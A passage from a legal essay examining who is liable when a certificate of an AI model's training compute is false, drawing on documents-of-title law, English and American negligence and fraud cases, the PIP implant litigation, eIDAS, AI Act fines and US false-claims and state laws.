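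Sea waybills and ship's delivery orders fit this better than bills of lading do. When a bill of lading changes hands, the old holder's right to sue ends, and if A's promise worked that way, B would lose its claim as soon as it sold the model. Under the 1992 Act, the person named in a sea waybill to receive the goods gains the right to sue, the shipper keeps its own right, and nobody has to surrender a document. A ship's delivery order is a carrier's undertaking to a particular person to deliver goods, often one buyer's share of a larger cargo. By analogy, A could sign a short undertaking to D by name, citing the digest 7c1e…09af, and sign another for the next buyer.

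A hundred buyers would then mean a hundred possible claims. A carrier can lose a given cargo only once, but A's exposure would grow with every copy of a popular model. A would surely insist on a cap for each buyer or on the total. If A capped the total, buyers would compete for it, and a register of who had claimed what would become useful after all.

The promise wouldn't work as a negotiable instrument. A promissory note must contain an unconditional promise to pay a fixed sum, and A would be promising to pay only if its figure was wrong. The closest example listed in the British Act is probably the cargo insurance certificate, which gives its holder no right to goods but lets them claim money if something goes wrong.

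A statute could create these rights without relying on every contract in the chain, as the 1992 Act did for bills of lading. It would have to settle who counts as a holder, what margin of error is acceptable, how much an issuer can owe, and how long a buyer has to claim. The one-year limit that defeated the bank would be a poor choice. The statute could leave out the requirement of exclusive control but copy the British Act's factors for judging whether an electronic system is reliable, such as independent audits and security measures. Those factors would apply to the log or registry that stores the certificates.

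Even then, the rights could be enforced only against the issuer. The European Commission could still find that C's version took 1.05×10²⁵ FLOP, whatever A had signed, and a publisher whose pirated book was in the training data could still sue. A's promise would shift the cost of a false certificate to A but would not change D's own duties.

### Warehouse receipts for processors

One company already applies the law of documents of title to AI chips rather than models. USD.AI, a lending platform, describes in *GWRTs* (2025) how it issues warehouse receipts for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips developers use for training. When a business installs GPUs in a data centre, the platform issues a receipt for them as an NFT, a unique digital token. The business deposits the token to borrow stablecoins, digital tokens pegged to a currency. It can keep earning money from the chips but can't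 remove them until it repays the loan. The platform claims that whoever holds the receipt has legal title to the hardware.

This is a promoter's account, and it makes at least one legal error. It claims that a 2023 amendment to Article 12 of the UCC explicitly included electronic documents of title. The New York State Senate's *Section 12-102* explicitly excludes them from the records that Article 12 covers, as does the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' text. The scheme could still work, because Article 7 separately recognises electronic documents of title. But the platform would have to satisfy Article 7's test of control, and it doesn't explain how its tokens do so.

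Its central step is to treat the data centre as a warehouse, which under Article 7 is a business that stores goods for hire. But a data centre supplies power, cooling and a network connection to machines that their owner is using, so a court might see it as renting out space and services. The answer could depend on who has physical control of the racks and whether the operator has agreed to hold the chips for whoever has the token. *GWRTs* cites no court decision on the point, and the platform itself describes the classification as previously untried.

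The title a warehouse receipt gives its holder generally doesn't override a legal interest that someone else had in the goods before they were stored, unless that person agreed to the arrangement. If the business had bought its GPUs with a bank loan secured on them, the bank might have a stronger claim than the token holder. Anyone lending against such a receipt would want a lawyer to check the data centre's contract and search for earlier claims on the chips.

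Suppose all of this held up and A had pledged its 5,000 chips this way. A lender with the receipt could seize the chips if A defaulted. Title works here because each chip is a physical object in one place, so the borrower no longer has it once the lender takes it. The receipt would not show which model the chips had trained, and it would pass to the next lender without any connection to the weights A had sold to B.

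The receipt might help D a little as evidence. If it listed the type and number of chips and the dates the data centre held them, D could compare it with the hardware line in A's compute entry. Like the cloud company's invoice, it would support only an upper limit on the compute of those chips.

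## Who is liable when a certificate is false?

A buyer who relies on a false certificate may have a claim against whoever signed it, but the claim is hard to win without a contract with the signer or proof of fraud. No court appears to have decided such a case about an AI model. The closest precedents concern bank references, company accounts and medical devices.

Suppose A's certificate gives 8×10²⁴ FLOP and carries an independent auditor's signature, but the true figure is 1.1×10²⁵ because A's chips ran at 51.4% of their peak speed, not 37.4%. The error is 37.5% of the reported figure, so the Commission's 30% margin doesn't cover it. B and C passed the certificate on without knowing it was wrong. D bought C's version for €300,000 and built a product on it.

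A's own model took 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP to train, which is above the EU threshold, but A never notified the Commission. When the Commission finds out, it has A withdraw the model from the EU market. C stops supplying its version, which contains A's weights, and D has to replace the model in its product. New testing and lost sales cost D €2 million.

### D's contract with C

C's own certificate is accurate, and C doesn't guarantee A's certificate just by passing it on. Under warranties like those that sellers of documents of title give, C would be liable only if it knew that A's figure was false. D therefore needs either a promise from C about A's figure or a statement that C made itself.

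If C had written in a sales brochure that the model took 1.05×10²⁵ FLOP in total, it would have repeated A's error as its own claim. Under the UK's Misrepresentation Act 1967, a seller in C's position must pay damages for a false statement that led to the contract unless it proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. C had a certificate with two signatures, one from an auditor, which would probably count as reasonable grounds.

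If C had warranted the total outright, its honest belief would be no defence. But C's standard terms might cap its liability at the price and exclude lost profits. The UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 allows many such terms only if they are reasonable, and courts consider the parties' bargaining power and whether either could have insured against the loss. Between two companies of similar size, a cap at the price has a good chance of being upheld.

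D would then recover €300,000 of its €2 million. C could claim that sum from B, and B from A, if B and A had given matching warranties. Even if everyone pays, A pays only €300,000 for its false figure, because each company can claim no more than it paid.

D has no contract with A, but an English court once found a contract between two parties in a similar position. In Shanklin Pier v Detel Products (1951), a paint maker told a pier's owner that its paint would last seven to ten years, and the owner had its contractors buy it. The paint lasted about three months. The owner had bought nothing from the maker, but the court held that the maker had given its assurance under a separate contract, in return for the owner specifying its paint. D could argue the same if it had written to A before the purchase and A had confirmed the figure. That argument would be much harder to make if D had only read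 the certificate.

The auditor's contract is with A and probably restricts use of the auditor's report to A. Without a promise from A or the auditor, D has to rely on tort law, which covers wrongs between people who have no contract.

### Proving fraud

The usual definition of fraud in English law comes from Derry v Peek (1889). The directors of a tramway company had told investors that the company had the right to use steam power. It still needed official consent, which the directors honestly expected to get but did not receive. The House of Lords held that a false statement is fraudulent only if its maker knows it is false, doesn't believe it, or doesn't care whether it is true. The directors were not liable for fraud because they honestly believed what they had said, even if they were careless in believing it.

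A has committed fraud if its engineers measured 51.4% and a manager wrote 37.4%, but not if its staff took the 37.4% figure from another company's run and believed it.

Proving fraud would remove most of D's other problems. D wouldn't need a contract with A, provided that A meant people like D to rely on the certificate, which is the purpose of a certificate. A couldn't rely on a liability cap in its contract with B, or argue that D should have checked the figure more carefully. A would owe D for all losses that followed directly from the lie, including ones A couldn't have foreseen.

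D has to prove what A believed, and the evidence is in A's files. A lawsuit helps because English and American courts make the parties disclose relevant documents. D's expert could read the training log that A had refused to show buyers, hash it, and compare the result with the digest that A signed on 25 February 2026. If the log recorded 1.83×10¹³ tokens, the architecture-based formula would give 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP. If A had falsified the log before signing the digest, D would need a witness or the cloud company's records.

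### Careless statements

Negligence is easier to prove than fraud, but courts restrict who can sue for it when the only harm is financial. Courts do this because anyone can read and repeat a statement, so one careless sentence could cause losses far out of proportion to the mistake. Four authorities, two English and two American, set different limits on who can sue.

In Hedley Byrne v Heller (1963), an advertising agency asked, through its own bank, whether a client could pay its bills. The client's bank replied that the client was good for its ordinary business, but gave the reference "without responsibility". The client failed and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords accepted for the first time that someone who takes on responsibility for a statement can owe a duty of care without a contract. The agency still lost its case because of the bank's disclaimer.

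In Caparo v Dickman (1990), Caparo bought shares in a company called Fidelity and then took it over, relying on audited accounts that showed a profit of about £1.3 million. Caparo sued the auditors, alleging that Fidelity had really made a loss. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care, because the law required the audit to help shareholders supervise the company, not to guide people buying shares. To owe such a duty, an auditor would have to know that its statement would reach a particular person or an identifiable class, for a particular kind of transaction, and that they would probably rely on it.

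American courts had faced the problem earlier, in Ultramares v Touche (1931). Accountants certified that a rubber importer was worth about $1 million when it was insolvent. They supplied 32 signed copies, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders. Ultramares lent the importer money and lost it. New York's highest court rejected the negligence claim, with Judge Cardozo warning that accountants could otherwise face liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The court allowed the fraud claim to go to a new trial, since accountants who certify accounts without genuinely believing them may be committing fraud.

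Section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American law that many state courts follow, is less strict. A business that carelessly supplies false information is liable to a limited group of people whom it intends to guide, or whom it knows its client intends to guide. The loss must come from the transaction the business had in mind or a substantially similar one.

| Authority | Who can sue over a careless statement | D's claim against the auditor |
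|---|---|---|
| Hedley Byrne | Someone to whom the speaker accepted responsibility | Probably fails if the certificate disclaims responsibility to buyers |
| Caparo | A known person or class, for a known kind of transaction | Good if the auditor signed for later buyers, poor if it signed for a regulator |
| Ultramares | Someone whose relationship with the speaker is almost contractual | Poor, unless the auditor dealt with D |
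| Section 552 | A limited group that the speaker or its client means to guide | Arguable if A licenses the model to a few companies, poor if anyone can download it |

The wording of the certificate could therefore decide the case. If the auditor wrote that it had checked A's figure "for the use of companies that acquire this model or a version of it", D would be in the class it had in mind. If it wrote "for A's use only", D would probably lose.

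A disclaimer isn't always effective. In Smith v Eric S Bush (1989), a surveyor valued a modest house for a mortgage lender, knowing that the buyer would rely on the report, and the House of Lords held the surveyor's disclaimer unreasonable. But the judges were thinking of ordinary home buyers who couldn't easily pay for a second survey. D is a company and could have hired its own auditor, although A might not have let that auditor see the logs.

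The same tests apply to A if it was merely careless. D's case against A is somewhat stronger, because A trained the model, knew the facts and profited from the sale.

Even if the auditor or A owed D a duty, D would have to show that the false figure caused its loss. The three certificates already added up to 1.05×10²⁵ FLOP, so A would argue that D knew it was buying a model above the threshold. D would answer that A's own run appeared to be below the threshold, so nobody in the chain seemed to have broken a duty to notify.

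English courts apply a further test, which the House of Lords set out in a 1996 case about property valuers. Someone who only supplies information is usually liable only for loss that wouldn't have occurred if the information had been true. If A had really used 8×10²⁴ FLOP, the Commission would have had no reason to act against A, so D's loss passes the test. But if the Commission had acted against C's version because of its total compute, it might have done the same at 1.05×10²⁵ FLOP, the total if A's figure had been right. D would then recover little or nothing, because the loss would have happened anyway.

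### The breast implant cases

In 2008, Elisabeth Schmitt received breast implants in Germany, made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). Two years later, French authorities established that PIP had used industrial silicone, and the company became insolvent. Schmitt sued TÜV Rheinland, the "notified body" that PIP had appointed to audit its quality system for EU certification. She asked for €40,000 and argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices.

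In *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records, but must take all necessary steps once there is evidence that a device may not comply. The court accepted that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but it left the conditions for compensating patients to national law. Palmer and Campbell (2017) point out in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* that this sent the question of direct liability back to the national courts.

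The French and German courts disagreed. According to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable to French victims in 2013, whether or not PIP had deceived it, while every German court that had considered the matter rejected such claims. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017. After further appeals in France, a Paris appeal court found TÜV liable in 2021.

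D's position is weaker than Schmitt's in one respect, because EU law gave TÜV a role in protecting patients but gives auditors of training compute no role in protecting buyers. The AI Act uses notified bodies for some high-risk AI systems, but not for the compute of general-purpose models. D would be relying on an audit that A had commissioned voluntarily.

The ruling is more useful as a guide to what an auditor has to check. Comparing the utilisation figure with the token count in the log would have exposed the error, but reading A's cloud invoice wouldn't have, because the invoice doesn't show utilisation. Under the standard in Schmitt, an auditor wouldn't have to open the log until something looked wrong, though an unexplained utilisation figure might be enough. D would want the auditor's contract to require the comparison in every case.

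### Would EU trust-service law apply?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), known as eIDAS, governs companies that provide electronic signatures, time-stamps and similar "trust services". Under Article 13, a provider must compensate anyone it harms, intentionally or negligently, by breaking its obligations under the regulation, even if the victim has no contract with it.

If a provider is "qualified", meaning that a national supervisor has approved it, a court presumes that it was negligent unless it proves otherwise. With any other provider, the victim has to prove negligence. Britain kept this rule after leaving the EU, in its own version of Article 13, *Liability and burden of proof*.

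The presumption would help D a great deal, since D can't see how an auditor did its work. But D would still have to show that the provider broke a specific obligation and that this caused the loss.

The definitions are broader than one might expect. Since an amendment in 2024, trust services have included issuing "electronic attestations of attributes", and an attribute can be a characteristic "of an object" as well as of a person. The training compute of a model could fit that description. Whether a certificate is covered depends on who issues it:

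- **A's own certificate** almost certainly isn't. A is making a statement about its own product, not providing a service that others normally pay for.
- **The company that vouches for A's signing key** is covered, but only for the link between the key and A's name. It would be liable if it had let an impostor register as A. Here the signature is genuine, so it has done nothing wrong.
- **The time-stamping authority** is covered for the time it recorded, which is also correct.
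- **The auditor** might be, if it is established in the EU and sells signed attestations about models as a service.

There are good arguments that the regulation does not cover the auditor. It requires qualified providers to verify attributes of the person or company that receives the attestation, which suggests facts such as a professional licence. It also exempts services used only within closed systems that a defined group of participants has agreed on, so it would not cover a registry open only to its members. No court or supervisor appears to have applied the regulation to an AI model.

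A provider can also limit its liability in advance by telling customers about restrictions on the use of its service. If third parties can recognise those restrictions, the provider isn't liable for losses from uses beyond them. Evrotrust, a qualified provider, puts such limits in its terms and conditions, according to its *Liability*. D wants an auditor's attestation only to decide whether a model is above a legal threshold, but the auditor could prohibit that use.

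### Fines under the AI Act

*Article 101* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million, or up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover if that turnover exceeds €500 million. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, so a careless miscount of training compute can be enough.

The Commission could fine A for failing to notify it. If A repeated the 8×10²⁴ figure in reply to a formal request, the Commission could also fine it for supplying incorrect information. Signing a false certificate for B isn't in itself grounds for a Commission fine, because B is not the Commission. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, and let A respond to its preliminary findings.

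D can start this process if it builds A's model into its own AI system, because the Act lets such companies file a reasoned complaint about a model's provider. The European Commission says the complaint must contain certain minimum information. A successful complaint could lead to a fine for A and a public finding that D could use in court, but D would receive none of the fine.

Repeating A's figure could also expose D to a fine. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII* describes a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to a notified body or national authority that has asked for it. If D's product were a high-risk system and D copied A's number into its reply, D would have to explain why it believed the number.

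### The False Claims Act

In the United States, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Suppose C sold its version to a federal agency for $2 million, billed in 24 monthly invoices, and concealed that the model descended from foreign weights. If the government could show that it would not have paid had it known, C could owe up to $6 million plus 24 penalties.

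The law firm Baker Botts analysed this risk for the March 2026 draft of GSA's clause, before GSA dropped its outright ban on foreign AI. It noted that the White House budget office had described compliance as "material to contract eligibility and payment". A false statement creates liability under the Act only if it is material, which roughly means that the government would have refused to pay had it known the truth. The budget office's description alone doesn't establish materiality. In one case about the origin of goods, a court found that a breach wasn't material because the government had kept buying after learning of it.

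Baker Botts's main complaint was that contractors would have to certify facts about their AI suppliers that they had no practical way to check. *GSA's Proposed AI Clause* (Letson, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) reads the draft the same way and concludes that a contractor would be directly liable for its suppliers' compliance. An honest contractor has some protection, because the Supreme Court held in 2023 that "knowingly" depends on what the defendant actually believed. But deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard also count as knowledge, so C couldn't protect itself by refusing to ask where the weights came from.

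Baker Botts expects whistleblowers to sue the company that holds the contract rather than the one that controls the technology. But the Act also covers anyone who knowingly causes someone else to submit a false claim, so if A had lied about its model's ancestry and knew that C sold to the government, A could be a defendant too. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 new cases in the 2025 fiscal year, and they normally receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. An engineer at A who kept the real logs would therefore have a financial reason to come forward that no buyer can offer.

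The Act is less useful against a false compute figure than against a false claim about origin. GSA's clause doesn't require a training compute figure, so a false one would matter under the Act only if an agency had made training compute a condition of the purchase.

### State penalties

California's Senate Bill 53 prohibits developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The largest developers also may not misrepresent how they follow their own safety frameworks. Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. A reasonable statement made in good faith is not a violation.

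Illinois went further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a similar ban on false statements, also with a good-faith exception. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

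The Illinois law also regulates the relationship between developer and auditor, which ordinary contracts governed in the breast implant cases. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, the fee can't depend on the result, and the lead auditor must sign the report. The penalties that Morrison Foerster lists apply to developers, so a careless auditor would mainly risk liability under ordinary negligence law.

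None of this helps D, because A's training compute is about a ninth of the 10²⁶ threshold, the Illinois audit covers safety procedures rather than compute, and the Illinois law expressly gives private parties no right to sue. The bans on false statements concern catastrophic risk and safety frameworks. A developer that understated its compute to escape these laws would be liable mainly for failing to follow them.

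No authority appears to have penalised anyone yet for a false statement about a model's training compute or provenance. The Commission has been able to impose fines only since August 2026, and the Illinois law is not yet in force.

### A miscount, a broken chip and a lie

A's figure could have been wrong for different reasons. A may have assumed the wrong utilisation. The attested software may have counted correctly, but an intruder may have used a flaw in the chips' firmware to alter the reports without A's knowledge. Or A may have known the true total and signed a lower one.

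| | Honest miscount | Broken attestation | Deliberate lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud claim against A | No | No | Yes |
| Negligence claim against A | If A was careless and D was entitled to rely on the figure | Only if A ignored a known flaw | Possible, but fraud is worth more |
| Promise by A that the figure is right | Broken, up to any cap | Broken, up to any cap | Broken, and a cap gives little protection |
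| Claim against the auditor | If it didn't compare the figure with the token count | If researchers had already published the flaw | If it missed warning signs |
| AI Act fine for A | If A was negligent | Unlikely, unless A was negligent | Yes |

D is worst off in the case of the broken chip, because possibly nobody was at fault. The chip maker truthfully certified that the chip's key was genuine and said nothing about A's model. Its terms of sale probably exclude lost profits, and D has no contract with it. Only a promise that holds regardless of fault, such as a warranty from A to later buyers, would cover this loss.

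A false certificate can move from one of these categories to another over time. Suppose A made an honest miscount and discovered it in January 2027, after D had bought the model. A's later silence couldn't have caused D's purchase. But if A kept supplying the old certificate to new buyers, it would be knowingly making a false statement, and a buyer in March could sue for fraud. Promptly correcting the certificate through the status list therefore protects A legally as well as helping D.

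### Insurance, caps and accredited issuers

Insurance would address the problem Schmitt faced, that the company responsible had no money. EU law already requires qualified trust service providers to have sufficient financial resources, liability insurance or both. An insurer might also inspect A's records before agreeing to cover it, and charge less if the count is independent.

But insurance covers the worst cases poorly. Policies usually exclude the policyholder's own fraud, so an insurer might refuse to pay if A had lied, though a policy covering the auditor's negligence could still pay. A single false figure would also cause many losses at once. If a hundred companies like D each lost €2 million, the claims would total €200 million, and a €10 million policy would pay each company 5% of its loss. Insurers also have no claims history for model certificates, so they would have to guess at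 early premiums.

Capping liability addresses the worry that Cardozo raised. Without a cap, one false certificate for a popular model could bankrupt an auditor that charged a modest fee to sign it, and sensible auditors would refuse to sign. But a cap also weakens the incentive to check. Suppose a thorough audit costs €500,000 more than a basic one and cuts the chance of a false certificate from 2% to 0.5%. If the auditor would be liable for €200 million, the thorough audit reduces its expected liability by €3 million. With a €10 million cap, the reduction is only €150,000, so the auditor would do the basic audit.

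A cap that applied only to honest mistakes would limit the damage, and under English law a company already cannot exclude liability for its own fraud. Another option is a grace period for an issuer that corrects its compute figure within, say, 30 days of finding the error. According to Crowell & Moring, GSA's June 2026 draft took a similar approach to the government's political neutrality requirements, making contractors pay an agency's costs of removing a system only after specific written notice and a chance to fix the problem. A grace period would suit regulators better than buyers, because D's loss is the same however quickly A corrects the figure.

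An accreditation scheme would let D rely on a public list of approved issuers. eIDAS provides a model. Qualified providers pay for an audit at least every 24 months, national authorities publish lists of them, and a supervisor can withdraw qualified status from a provider that doesn't fix its failings. Countries must also set the maximum fine at no less than €5 million or, for companies, 1% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. Together with the presumption of negligence, such a scheme would spare D from investigating an auditor it had never heard of.

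TÜV Rheinland was officially designated and still missed the industrial silicone. An accreditor checks an issuer's general procedures and may never look at the file on A's model. Approval could also be so expensive that only a few large firms stay in the market, each dependent on the developers it certifies. The Illinois rules on fees and financial interests reduce that dependence but don't remove it as long as the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

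The proposals work better together. Without insurance, D could win a judgment against an accredited auditor that can't pay it. If auditors are insured but not accredited, the insurer has to decide what a proper check is. Neither proposal would cover compute figures consistently until issuers agree on a counting method, because a court has to decide what a figure should include before it can call the figure false.
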